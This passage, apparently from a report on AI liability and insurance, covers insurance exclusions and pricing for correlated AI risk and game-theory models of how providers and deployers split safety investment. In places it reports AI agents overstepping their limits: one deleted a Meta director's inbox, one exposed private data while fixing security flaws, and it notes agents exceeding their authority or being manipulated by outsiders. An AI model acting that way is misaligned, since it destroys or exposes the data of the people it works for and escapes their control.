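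Investors didn't learn of the rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September 2026 on a single date, and the companies that suffer the attacks usually didn't supply the AI. If an attack takes down a hospital's systems and its owner's shares fall, the market is punishing the hospital for its security, not the company whose model the attackers used. Customers may never find out which model it was.

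Records of what customers bought would be better evidence. Researchers would need to know how many customers renewed their contracts, how much work they moved to another provider, what discounts they obtained and whether they added safety requirements to their purchasing rules. Researchers would also need to follow customers of companies that had no incident, because businesses often change AI models for reasons of cost and ability. Two years of data would be sensible, because companies took that long to return to normal after a nearby hurricane, so the data on the 2026 incidents would not be complete until 2028.

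## How insurers price, exclude and influence AI risk

Insurers must price harm before it happens because they collect premiums now and pay claims later. If premiums reflected how safe each customer's AI system was, deployers would pay for hidden risks every year, including the many years when nothing went wrong. Insurers can rarely set premiums that way yet. They know little about how their customers use AI, and they worry that one flawed model could cause thousands of claims at once. Many have prepared to exclude AI from ordinary business policies.

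### What goes into a premium

A premium covers the claims an insurer expects to pay, its expenses, and a charge for capital, which is the money investors stand to lose in a bad year.

Suppose one insurer covers all 1,000 deployers in the running example, and each policy pays the full $20 million if thieves get into the customer accounts. (A real liability policy would pay only what the deployer owed, which was $8 million in the earlier example.) Each deployer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a claim each year, so the expected annual loss is $20,000 per policy. If the failures are independent, the insurer averages one claim a year. It gets none in 37% of years, one in another 37%, and five or more in about 0.4%.

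The insurer needs $80 million to be able to pay four claims in one year. Premiums bring in $20 million for expected claims, or $20,000 per policy, and investors put up the other $60 million. If investors want a 10% annual return for risking their money, that costs the insurer $6 million a year, or $6,000 per policy. With another $6,000 for expenses, the premium is $32,000.

A larger insurer can charge less. With 10,000 such policies, it expects ten claims a year and gets 20 or more in only about 0.3% of years. To pay 19 claims, it needs $180 million from investors, and that capital adds just $1,800 to the cost of each policy.

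### When one model fails everywhere

Now suppose all 1,000 deployers use the same model, and a single flaw lets thieves into either all of them or none. If the chance of a break-in is 1 in 1,000 a year, the expected loss is still $20,000 per policy. But the insurer now gets no claims in 999 years out of 1,000 and $20 billion in claims in the other one.

| Yearly cost per policy | Independent failures | One shared failure |
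|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Expenses | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Charge for capital | $6,000 | About $2 million |
| Premium | $32,000 | About $2 million |

Hardly anyone would pay $2 million a year for a 1 in 1,000 chance of receiving $20 million. Selling more policies no longer helps the insurer either, because 10,000 of them would cost it $200 billion if they all paid out at once.

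The insurer may be tempted to ignore the problem because, like a deployer with few assets, it can't lose more than it has. If it accepts a 0.4% chance of going bankrupt each year, it can treat an event with a 0.1% chance as too rare to hold capital for. It could charge $26,000, make a profit nearly every year, and leave most of the $20 billion unpaid if thieves found the flaw.

Real losses would probably be less extreme, because deployers give their agents different permissions and a provider can correct a hosted model for everyone. Reinsurers, which insure insurers, can also back AI and hurricane policies with the same capital, because a major AI failure and a major hurricane are unlikely to happen in the same year. An insurer can also spread its policies across customers of different models, but if there were only three models, each failure would still cost it nearly $7 billion.

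Insurers worry about failures that hit many companies at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that the industry can't afford an AI provider's mistake that turns into "1,000 or 10,000 losses", according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent checks of AI systems, sponsored the work. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and concluded that dependence on a few models is the only new limit on what insurers can cover.

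Claims can also pile up at a single company. In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) gives the example of a badly calibrated AI camera on a production line. The camera could approve an entire defective run before anybody noticed, and the manufacturer would then face thousands of identical claims.

### From silent cover to exclusions

Insurers wrote most of today's business policies before generative AI was common. A policy that doesn't mention AI may still pay for AI losses, which is known as *silent cover*. The insurer hasn't charged for the risk, and the customer can't be sure it is covered until it makes a claim.

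Insurers had the same problem with hacking. The drug company Merck lost about $1.4 billion in the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, and its insurers argued that an exclusion for acts of war applied. The dispute lasted until 2024. In 2019 Lloyd's, the London insurance market, told its members that each policy must state whether it covers cyber losses. Many insurers excluded these losses from ordinary policies and sold separate cyber insurance.

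AI exclusions are developing in the same way. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, drafts standard wording that many American insurers use. Three optional ISO exclusions for generative AI became available in January 2026. The table combines Verisk's descriptions, published in Carrier Management, with invented examples.

| Form | Harm it excludes | Example |
|---|---|---|
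| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury | A shop's chatbot gives a customer dangerous advice about cleaning products |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only, such as libel | An AI-written advertisement libels a competitor |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, in cover for products and completed work | A part designed with generative AI breaks and injures its user |

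CG 40 47 is worded broadly, excluding harm "arising out of" generative AI. Lyons says the form defines generative AI as a machine-based model trained on data that can create content or responses. If a contractor used AI for one cost estimate, the exclusion could apply to a later claim from the same job, according to *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026). No leading court case has yet settled how far such clauses reach.

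But these forms change only general liability insurance, which mainly covers physical injury, damaged property and wrongs such as libel. They would make little difference in the running example, because the customers lose money. Such a loss is more likely to fall under cyber, crime or *errors-and-omissions* insurance, which covers mistakes in professional or technical services. The forms also would not have mattered much in the Air Canada case, where the loss was financial too.

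The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for other kinds of policy, including errors-and-omissions insurance and insurance that protects company directors. It bars claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. CSIS points out that a customer could therefore lose cover if someone suing it alleged, even falsely, that AI was involved.

### How far the exclusions have spread

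Insurers quickly filed to use the wording. Rosanes cites a review by the insurance marketplace Trades Coverage that found 4,078 filings of generative AI exclusions with state regulators by July 31, 2026, up from none a year earlier. Of these, 2,369 were already in force. According to CSIS, *The Information* reported in April that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI.

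None of these figures shows how many deployers have lost cover. Rosanes (2026), in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, uses the same 2,369 filings. An insurer that files one form in 40 states creates 40 records, even if it never adds the form to a policy. AIG, for example, has filed for an exclusion but has said it has no current plans to use it. Phillips (2026), in *Viewpoint*, reports that more than 60 insurance groups have filed exclusions but not all use them. A Verisk executive who helped write the ISO forms didn't know how many insurers were adopting them.

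Cyber insurers are generally clarifying how their policies apply to AI rather than excluding it, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). The difficult cases are those with no conventional attacker, such as when a company gives an agent access to its network to fix security flaws and the agent exposes private data. Some executives are discussing exclusions for losses that a single model causes at many companies, which would be the hardest losses to insure.

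In December 2026 the cyber insurer Coalition announced new wording that expressly covers some AI losses, according to Insurance Journal's *Markets/Coverages* (2026). For example, it covers a technology company whose customer sues because an AI product got worse over time. It also covers "LLMjacking", in which attackers take over a company's AI account and run up its bill. Phillips, who runs cyber underwriting at Coalition, criticises both policies that exclude AI losses and policies that don't mention them. Coalition has a commercial interest in this criticism because it sells an alternative.

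Silent cover, meaning policies that neither include nor exclude AI, is still common. More than 90% of the insurance exposure created by AI agents falls under such policies, according to a July 2026 report summarised in Rosanes's *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which insures AI agents and would benefit if buyers wanted specialist cover, wrote the report with researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and elsewhere.

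### Whether deployers notice an exclusion

An insurer that excludes AI risk from a deployer's policy doesn't want that risk at the current price. It applies the same clause to careful and careless customers, so the deployer can't tell from the exclusion whether its own system is safe, though it now has a stronger reason to find out.

In the running example, a deployer with ample assets expects to owe $8 million if the harm happens. As long as silent cover pays that bill, the safeguard saves the deployer nothing. If an exclusion in the deployer's cyber policy removes the cover, the safeguard saves the deployer $4,000 a year. That is still less than the safeguard's $8,000 cost, but a deployer facing a larger legal bill might now buy the safeguard, limit what the agent may do or look for other insurance.

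A deployer that doesn't notice the exclusion takes no more care than before. If it has only $5 million, its customers may bear part of the loss that the insurer would have paid. In the earlier calculation, $2.9 million of customers' valid claims went unpaid.

Many companies probably haven't noticed AI exclusions in their insurance. Most clients of insurance brokers haven't checked their cover for them, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026). The law firm Fenwick warns that insurers may also narrow cover through definitions and other wording, without a labelled AI exclusion, and that customers may discover this only when they claim. CSIS wants regulators to do what Lloyd's did for cyber losses and set a deadline for insurers to declare whether each kind of policy covers AI, excludes it or leaves the matter open.

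CSIS argues that many businesses treat an activity they can't insure as one they can't do. If so, exclusions would make deployers hold back before any harm occurred, but only if they had seen the exclusions. The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think fears about insuring AI will prove exaggerated, because existing policies already pay some AI claims and a separate market is likely to develop.

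### Policies written for AI

That market is still small. The table describes some of its products, using details from CSIS and Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026).

| Insurer | When the policy may pay | Limit or other condition |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | A model performs worse than an agreed target | Insurer and customer choose the measure in advance |
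| Armilla | A model underperforms, gives false output or breaks regulations | Up to $25 million per customer |
| AIUC | An AI agent causes a loss | Up to $50 million per customer, which must pass AIUC's safety standard |
| Testudo | Somebody sues over the customer's use of generative AI | For medium-sized and large companies |
| AXA XL | Attackers corrupt a model's data, or the customer infringes rights or breaks the EU's AI Act | Only for companies with their own generative models |
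| Cowbell | An agent exceeds its authority, exposes data or fails in other listed ways | For small American businesses, from January 2027 |

The AXA XL policy excludes companies that only use someone else's service, such as ChatGPT. CSIS thinks this is because an insurer can more easily check the training and testing of a company's own model than of one bought from a provider. Many deployers therefore can't buy this kind of cover. Cowbell's policy is meant for businesses that deploy AI agents, and its definition of an "AI Incident" includes outsiders manipulating an agent. It could cover some of the losses in the running example, depending on the contract and on whose money the thieves took.

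An insurance limit of $25 million or $50 million is enough for one deployer's $20 million loss but far too small for the largest AI providers. CSIS cites a report that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, whereas Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion in a single copyright settlement.

AIUC requires customers to meet its AIUC-1 standard for safety and reliability, with outside evaluations every quarter. This is the clearest case of an insurer making AI testing a condition of cover. Companies that already test thoroughly have the most reason to apply, so this isn't yet evidence that the requirement makes companies safer.

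Announcements of these products rarely include prices. The closest thing to price data is the Geneva Association's survey of 600 people who make insurance decisions for companies. More than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for policies that expressly covered generative AI. For a deployer whose current policy costs $50,000, an extra 10% is $5,000, which is less than the $8,000 expected cost of the legal bill alone in the running example, so customers who want AI cover may still find the price too high.

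Insurers can't easily calculate a fair price, either. Few companies have made AI claims, and the known losses range from C$812 at Air Canada to Anthropic's settlement. After Lloyd's insurers and other market participants answered a 2025 survey about AI, their trade association warned that most answers reflected opinions rather than data, because insurers collected little information about how customers used AI. It can also be hard to establish what an agent did after a loss has occurred. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* describes how investigators struggled to reconstruct what an agent had done, and why, after it deleted a Meta director's inbox.

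The insurer's ignorance can also drive away its safest customers. Suppose half of its customers have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing the $20 million harm, and half have a 1 in 10,000 chance. Their expected losses are $20,000 and $2,000. If the insurer can't tell them apart, it has to charge each at least $11,000. That is more than five times the safer customers' expected loss, so some of them will refuse to pay it. As they leave, the average risk rises and the insurer has to charge the others more. Economists call this *adverse selection*. It resembles Akerlof's market for used cars, except that here the buyer knows more than the seller.

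### When insurance rewards care

Insurance weakens a deployer's reason to take care unless the insurer restores it. The insurer can do so by offering a discount for safeguards, making the customer pay part of each loss, or refusing to cover anyone who doesn't meet its conditions.

A discount would work well if the insurer knew everything and the policy covered the whole $20 million harm. The safeguard would reduce expected claims by $10,000 a year, so the insurer could offer a discount of up to that amount, and the deployer would buy the safeguard for $8,000. That leaves only $2,000 a year for checking that the safeguard is there and works. A questionnaire is much cheaper than a technical inspection, even if much less reliable.

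If the law makes the deployer pay only $8 million, the safeguard saves the insurer just $4,000 in expected claims. Even an insurer with perfect information might then have no reason to offer a large enough discount. Insurance can make deployers pay in advance only for harm that they are liable for and that someone claims.

A *deductible*, the first part of a loss that the customer must pay, gives the customer little incentive to reduce tail risks. If the deployer pays the first $1 million of a loss, the safeguard saves the deployer only $500 a year. Deductibles work better against frequent losses.

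An insurer can also require the safeguard without offering a discount. The deployer will then buy the safeguard if cover is worth more than the combined cost of the premium and the safeguard. But if a rival insurer doesn't require the safeguard, the deployer can save $8,000 by switching, so insurers may compete by asking fewer questions.

### What cyber insurance achieved

This is roughly what happened in cyber insurance, according to *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025). In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to work out how to expand the market. Officials hoped that insurers would learn from past claims which precautions worked and charge less to companies that used them, as fire insurers do for buildings with sprinklers.

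The market grew, but insurers never learned enough to do this well. Many companies didn't report attacks, and attackers changed their methods, so one year's claims were a poor guide to the next year's. A surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers. Insurers also had a reason not to investigate too closely, because people suing a customer might obtain the findings and use them in court.

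Most insurers relied on questionnaires. A company could truthfully report that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, even if it had forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. Since insurers couldn't tell good security from bad, most set premiums by the customer's revenue and industry. A company that improved its security usually paid the same premium as before.

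Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same outcome for AI insurance, because AI systems are even harder to assess and companies hide many of their failures. They think narrow guarantees of a model's performance can work, since insurers have sold them for years. But they conclude that only rules that apply before harm, such as required tests and incident reports, are likely to change how companies protect their AI systems.

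Schwarcz and Wolff make a strong case against relying on discounts, but it is less clear that cyber insurers had almost no effect on security. They acknowledge that insurers sometimes require particular precautions, and Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard. A company that installs multi-factor authentication to get cover is safer even if its premium doesn't fall. But neither source compares similar companies with and without insurance, so it is hard to tell how much security insurers added beyond what companies would have bought anyway.

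Insurers can require multi-factor authentication because experts agree that it helps. They could also require deployers to cap how much money an AI agent can move in a day. A requirement against a rare failure that nobody has identified would be harder to write.

### A mandate for the largest risks

The main argument that insurance can do better is Cristian Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025). Trout accepts that insurance often makes customers less careful and asks when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh that effect. Trout works at AIUC, which gains if companies buy AI insurance, although AIUC didn't fund this research.

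According to Trout, insurers have most to offer where companies would otherwise take far too little care. That is most likely with catastrophes that hurt people who aren't the company's customers. These victims can't punish the company by taking their business elsewhere, the damage may exceed what it can pay, and its managers may be too confident to take the risk seriously. Market pressure already does more to discipline companies over small losses and harm to customers, so insurers have less to add there.

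Trout doesn't expect a suitable market to appear on its own. A law would have to make the leading AI developers buy cover for catastrophes, preferably from one specialised insurer and ideally from a *mutual*, an insurer owned by its customers. Each developer would then help pay for the others' disasters, and so have a reason to want them to be careful. Trout would also bar developers from relying only on a *captive*, an insurance company they own, because no outside insurer would then have a reason to check their work.

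This proposal avoids some of the problems Schwarcz and Wolff describe. Cyber insurers compete for thousands of customers and can spend only a little on inspecting each one. A single insurer covering a few developers could afford specialists, and its customers couldn't switch to a rival that asked fewer questions. But it would still have hardly any past catastrophes to base a price on, and customers would have no alternative if it charged too much or required the wrong precautions.

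In the running example, an insurer responsible for the whole loss would pay for the $500,000 model test because it would save $10 million a year in expected claims. But the provider's insurer would save only $50,000 a year, because the provider owes its customers so little under current contracts. Trout therefore thinks compulsory insurance works best when the law places liability on one party without requiring proof of fault.

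Trout writes mainly about companies that develop the most advanced models. The argument is weaker for most deployers, because there are many of them, their failures often hurt their own customers, and the harm is usually far smaller than a catastrophe. Compulsory insurance might still help with small deployers that couldn't pay their victims, as it seems to have done with small oil and gas drillers in Texas. But it would help only if insurers could judge how safe an AI start-up was.

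### Nuclear plants and cars

Nuclear power is the closest precedent for Trout's proposal. In the 1950s private insurers wouldn't cover the full risk of an accident at a price that American utilities could pay. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made commercial nuclear power insurable by dividing the loss into layers. Each operator carries its own private insurance. If an accident costs more than that insurance covers, all the operators contribute to a shared second layer, and the federal government backs both layers.

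*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the AIUC report, sketches a similar arrangement for AI catastrophes. According to CSIS, it would have about $500 million of private cover and an industry fund in the low tens of billions of dollars, which might be enough for the $20 billion loss in the example. The report warns against copying America's terrorism insurance programme because it subsidises insurers and has encouraged them to take less care.

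Nuclear insurance can't show how much insurers would improve AI safety. The United States has roughly a hundred commercial reactors in known places, and a federal agency monitors all of them, so the effect of insurance is hard to separate from that of regulation. An accident at one plant also doesn't spread to the others, whereas a flaw in an AI model could cause losses at thousands of companies with different regulators. Insurers would then have to decide which of those losses belonged to the same event.

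Car insurance is a closer comparison for ordinary deployers. Massachusetts made liability insurance compulsory for drivers in 1927, and every other state except New Hampshire eventually followed. Insurers see many similar accidents, so they can estimate how likely a particular kind of driver is to have one. They can't do the same for an AI system that changes several times a year and has never had a serious failure.

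In 1959, car insurers founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, whose crash-test ratings have influenced how manufacturers design cars. AI insurers could likewise share the cost of testing widely used models and publish the results. Deployers could then choose a safer model before insurers worked out how much of a discount it should earn, though they would still have to test their own software and the permissions they give the model.

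## How providers and deployers divide safety investment

Providers and deployers can both make an AI system safer, and each can leave some of that work to the other. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that some safeguards, such as stopping a model from reproducing sensitive training data, work more reliably when built into the model than when every downstream company builds its own. But a provider can't foresee every risk that arises once a customer connects the model to particular tools, so deployers have to do some of the work.

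Game theory can be used to study how much each company will invest in safety. It assumes that each company chooses whatever earns it the most, given how the others will respond. Two recent models differ on whether a weak rule that binds only deployers can make the product less safe than no rule at all. Both assume that somebody already earns or saves money when the product is safer.

### A provider and a deployer that share revenue

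Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, start with one provider, one deployer and a single number for safety. The provider moves first and brings safety to a level *s*₀. The deployer then raises it to *s*₁, the safety of the finished product. The product earns revenue *r* for each unit of final safety, and the provider gets a share *δ* of that revenue. Their payoffs are:

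Provider: *δrs*₁ − *c*₀*s*₀²

Deployer: (1 − *δ*)*rs*₁ − *c*₁(*s*₁ − *s*₀)²

The numbers *c*₀ and *c*₁ set how expensive safety is for each company. Each company's cost rises with the square of its contribution, so doubling the contribution quadruples the cost.

In the simplest case, *r*, *c*₀ and *c*₁ all equal 1, and the companies split revenue equally. The deployer earns ½ for each extra unit of safety, and its marginal cost is 2(*s*₁ − *s*₀), so it adds 0.25 however much the provider has contributed. The provider can predict this, so it knows that each unit it contributes will raise final safety by one unit and earn it ½. Its marginal cost is 2*s*₀, so it also contributes 0.25. The finished product has a safety level of 0.5, and each company's payoff is ½ × 0.5 − 0.25², or 0.1875.

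### How a weak rule can make the product less safe

Suppose a regulator requires the deployer, but not the provider, to reach a minimum safety level, or floor, of *θ*. The deployer must either comply or abandon the product. If it abandons the product, both companies earn nothing.

If the provider invests nothing, the deployer would add only 0.25 on its own, so a floor *θ* above 0.25 forces it to invest more. At the floor, the deployer earns ½*θ* and spends *θ*², so it avoids a loss as long as *θ* is no more than 0.5. The provider also earns ½*θ* but pays nothing, which beats its old payoff of 0.1875 if *θ* is above 0.375.

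The provider therefore stops investing under any floor between 0.375 and 0.5, and safety falls from 0.5 to the floor. With a floor of 0.4, the deployer raises its contribution from 0.25 to 0.4, which doesn't make up for the 0.25 the provider withdrew. The provider's payoff rises to 0.2, and the deployer's drops to 0.04. The provider wouldn't gain by making a small contribution, because the deployer would cut its own by the same amount and safety would stay at the floor. With a floor below 0.375, the provider would lose by withdrawing, so safety stays at 0.5.

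In *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* (Fast Company Middle East, 2026), Laufer uses a food safety law as an analogy for letting AI companies outsource safety. If restaurants had to inspect every ingredient and large suppliers had no duties, suppliers might relax their own quality controls.

Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak floor on the deployer lowers safety however the two companies split the revenue, as long as each gets some. The range of harmful floors is narrower when the provider's share is small. If the provider gets 20%, only floors between 0.45 and 0.5 lower safety.

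Safety falls even if the companies can renegotiate their revenue shares after they learn of the rule. With a floor of 0.49, they maximise their combined payoff by giving the provider about 88% of the revenue, and safety drops slightly, from 0.5 to 0.49.

A regulator could avoid the harmful range if it knew how safe products would be without a rule. It probably wouldn't know this, and the same floor may apply to very different businesses. In one numerical example with three kinds of deployer, a single floor lowers safety for two of them.

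### Why rules for both companies can benefit both

If the regulator sets a floor of 0.5 for the provider and 1 for the deployer, the provider invests 0.5 and the deployer adds another 0.5. Safety doubles to 1, and each company's payoff rises from 0.1875 to 0.25 (½ × 1 − 0.5²).

The companies wouldn't reach this outcome voluntarily, even though both prefer it. Each unit of safety earns them 1 in total, but the company that pays for it gets only half, so each invests too little. If both promised to invest 0.5, the deployer could wait until the provider had invested and then add only 0.25. The deployer would earn 0.3125 instead of 0.25, and the provider would earn only 0.125. The provider expects this, so it doesn't invest 0.5.

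A rule that binds both companies makes the promises credible. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason companies sometimes call for regulation of their own industry.

The table compares these rules with two others, using the same formulas and an equal split of revenue.

| Rule | Provider adds | Deployer adds | Final safety | Provider's payoff | Deployer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
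| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Floor of 0.4 for deployer | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Floor of 1 for deployer | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Floor of 0.5 for provider | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| Floors of 0.5 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A strict floor on the deployer alone also raises safety to 1. But the provider then contributes just enough to keep the deployer from giving up, and the deployer earns nothing. A floor on the provider alone improves safety at the provider's expense. The case for setting floors for both companies in this example therefore depends on who pays for safety as well as on safety itself.

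These numbers illustrate a mechanism and don't measure the effects of any actual law. The later journal version, *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (2026), states that the results show what can happen and are not observations about current AI policy.

### Competing deployers that negotiate their fees

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider and several deployers that compete for the same customers. The deployers might be travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give wrong advice about cancelling a booking. Such accidents cost the agencies money through fines or lost reputation. Both the provider and the agencies can make accidents rarer by collecting more examples for safety training.

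The provider invests first and then negotiates a fee with each deployer. Each deployer next decides how much safety training to add, and finally they all compete for customers. A deployer's own investment, *k*\*, follows this rule:

*k*\* = max(0, *k*ₘ − *n*^*ρ*)

Here *n* is the provider's investment, measured in training examples. The provider's examples are less relevant to a deployer's work than the deployer's own. *ρ*, between 0 and 1, measures how well they carry over, so the provider's investment is worth *n*^*ρ* to a deployer. If *ρ* is ½, 625 of the provider's examples are worth 25 of the deployer's. The deployer wants a total of *k*ₘ and adds whatever is missing. The "max" means it adds nothing if the provider has already done enough.

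To find *k*ₘ, the deployer weighs accidents against the price of data. Its accidents cost it *Ab*/(*k* + *n*^*ρ*)^*β*, and its own data costs *λk*. In these formulas:

- *b* is the accident cost, per unit sold, that more training can reduce.
- *A* is how strongly the deployer's profit depends on its cost per unit.
- *β* is how quickly accidents become rarer as training data grows.
- *λ* is the price of one more example.

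The deployer keeps buying examples until the next one costs as much as it saves, which gives

*k*ₘ = (*βbA*/*λ*)^(1/(1 + *β*))

Suppose, for illustration, that *β* is 1, *bA* is $10,000, *λ* is $1 and *ρ* is ½. Each deployer then wants a total of 100. If the provider collects 625 examples, worth 25 to each deployer, every deployer adds 75. If it collects 2,500, worth 50, every deployer adds 50. If it collects 10,000 or more, deployers add nothing.

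A survey would record a deployer that adds no safety measures of its own as doing no safety work, even if its model is already safer than anything the deployer would have paid for itself. This may be true of some of the British financial firms that rely on their suppliers' assurances, but others may underestimate what an accident would cost them.

### Who pays for the provider's work

The provider collects its data once, and all its customers benefit, much as they would from a single test of a shared model. Customers repay the provider through their fees. In Tsoy's model, the provider and each deployer split the deployer's gain from using AI. The provider's share, *φ*, measures its bargaining power. If a safer AI model saves a deployer $100 and *φ* is ½, the provider can charge $50 more.

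Suppose the provider has 100 customers, *φ* is ½, each customer pays a flat subscription, and the provider's examples also cost $1 each. Increasing its investment from 625 to 2,500 examples would cost the provider another $1,875 and let each deployer buy 25 fewer examples, saving the deployers $2,500 in total. The provider and its customers would gain $625 overall, but the provider could raise its fees by only $1,250 in total. It would therefore lose $625, so it stops at 625 examples. The deployers would be better off paying it to do more, but each negotiates separately, and a deployer that paid extra would be funding a benefit its rivals share.

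In this example, the provider's underinvestment wastes money but doesn't make the product less safe, because deployers make up the shortfall. If the provider had 1,000 customers with the same stakes, it would invest about 18,400. That would be worth 136 to each deployer, more than the 100 they want, so the provider's investment alone would determine the product's safety.

Tsoy also finds that the provider invests more in safety when deployers pay a flat subscription than when they pay for each token, the small unit of text that a model processes. A per-token fee raises a deployer's cost for every sale, so the deployer sells less and the provider recovers less of the value of its safety work.

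### When deployers invest more than their industry would like

A deployer with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take customers from its rivals. Those customers are a gain for the deployer but not for the industry as a whole. Competition can therefore push deployers to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit.

Tsoy measures how similar the deployers' products are with a number *γ*, where 0 would mean unrelated and 1 identical. With ten deployers and *γ* at 0.5, a small reduction in a deployer's costs is worth four times as much to the deployer as to the industry. If each deployer wants a total of 100, as in the example, the industry's profit would be highest at a total of 50.

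This result counts against the simple view that competition makes deployers neglect safety, but it doesn't show that they invest too much for everybody else. Tsoy also calculates market welfare, which adds customers' gains from the product to the industry's profit. By that measure, the best total investment in this example is about 97, close to what the deployers choose.

Market welfare leaves out the harm that customers suffer in accidents. When Tsoy adds this harm in an extension, the best level of investment rises if training can prevent most of it. If training can't, the best level may fall, because safer products are cheaper to supply, so deployers sell more of them and more customers encounter the remaining accidents.

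Competition can also reduce investment. As more deployers enter the market, each sells less and has less profit at stake, so its target *k*ₘ falls. A deployer can therefore invest more than is best for its industry but less than it would with fewer rivals.

### What minimum standards do in Tsoy's model

In Tsoy's model, a minimum standard for either the provider or the deployers never reduces total safety investment. In the example with 100 deployers, each already reaches 100, so a floor of 80 changes nothing. With a floor of 120, each deployer adds 95 instead of 75, and the provider stays at 625.

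By contrast, if a floor requires the provider to collect 2,500 examples, each deployer cuts its own contribution from 75 to 50, and the total stays at 100. The floor makes the same level of safety cheaper to reach but doesn't raise it. To raise safety through the provider alone, a regulator would have to require more than 10,000 examples.

In this model, strict standards reduce profits, so deployers may stop using AI or the provider may leave the market. A regulator could subsidise safety work instead. A subsidy to deployers raises total safety investment while they are still adding their own data, but once the provider does all the safety work, the subsidy has to go to the provider.

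### Why the models disagree

Tsoy says the disagreement over weak downstream rules arises because of how Laufer and colleagues model the cost of safety, and because they don't model competition and bargaining directly. The two worked examples show why costs and bargaining matter.

The cost functions determine how a deployer responds if the provider stops investing. In Laufer and colleagues' example, the deployer always adds 0.25, because each further step costs it more than the last. Without the provider it would reach only 0.25, so a floor of 0.4 forces it to do more, and the provider can exploit that. In Tsoy's example, every additional training example costs the same, and the deployer tops up to 100 whatever the provider does. A floor of 80 therefore wouldn't change what the deployer does, and the provider can't exploit it. Competition changes the deployer's target, but a deployer without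 rivals would also top up to its target.

The timing of bargaining determines whether the provider gets paid for saving deployers work. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the companies agree on revenue shares before either invests. Once a safety floor fixes the final product's safety level, the provider's investment reduces the deployer's costs but earns the provider no extra revenue. In Tsoy's model, the companies negotiate the fee after the provider has invested, so a deployer pays more for an AI model that needs less further safety work.

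Neither model has been tested against actual contracts, so it is hard to say which describes the AI industry better. Tsoy's would fit a provider that could charge more for an AI model that makes compliance easier. But Tsoy assumes that deployers know how much the provider has invested when they negotiate. If they don't, then with or without a rule, the provider has the same problem as the seller of a good used car in Akerlof's market, whose buyers won't pay more for quality they can't verify.

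Both models also treat one company's safety work as a partial substitute for the other's, which it may not be. In Fast Company Middle East, Laufer gives the example of software that summarises doctors' notes. The software company can't easily find weaknesses inherited from the AI model, and the model's provider can't anticipate every clinical use. If only the provider can fix a flaw, a minimum safety standard for the deployer may require something the deployer can't deliver. Laufer and colleagues also acknowledge that adapting an AI model to perform better can weaken its safeguards, but they assume in their analysis that a deployer can only add safety.

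Tsoy argues that competition among several providers would lower fees but leave safety investment unchanged, as long as deployers can't switch easily. Deployers that use a free open-weight model would have to do all the additional safety work themselves, and Tsoy expects their total safety investment to be generally lower.

### Passing liability on in fees

In Tsoy's main model, only deployers pay for accidents, which is roughly what providers' standard contracts try to achieve. Tsoy finds that if the law makes the provider pay part of the bill without changing the total, safety investment and profits stay the same, because the provider passes its share on to deployers through higher fees.

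In the running example, a deployer with ample assets expects to pay victims an average of $8,000 a year. If the law moved half of that to the provider, the provider could raise the deployer's fee by $4,000, and the deployer's total cost would stay the same. The provider's incentive to make the model safer wouldn't change much either, because it would profit from safety by paying less in damages instead of by charging a higher fee.

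This result depends on the two companies negotiating over the deployer's safety investment as well as the fee, as they do when Tsoy adds provider liability. If the provider couldn't check how careful the deployer was, moving half of the bill to the provider could make the deployer less careful, because the $8,000 safeguard would save the deployer only $2,000 a year instead of $4,000.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns that parties without liability underinvest in safety. It notes that an employee who approves an agent's final step may be exposed to liability for an error, while the designer of the faulty memory system that caused it is not. This warning seems to conflict with Tsoy's result, but both can hold if fees often fail to reflect safety. The provider in Tsoy's analysis bears the cost of accidents through its fees even when it isn't liable. A provider whose customers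 can't judge how safe its model is doesn't bear that cost, so making it liable could change what it does.

Provider liability can also increase the total the two companies pay, rather than just dividing it between them. A deployer with only $5 million can't pay all of the $8 million it would owe. If the provider had to cover the remaining $3 million, the two companies would together pay more than the deployer would alone. Tsoy finds that this added liability increases safety investment when training can prevent most of the accidents. When training can't, the extra cost mainly reduces profits, and safety investment may fall.

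### If deployers see no risk

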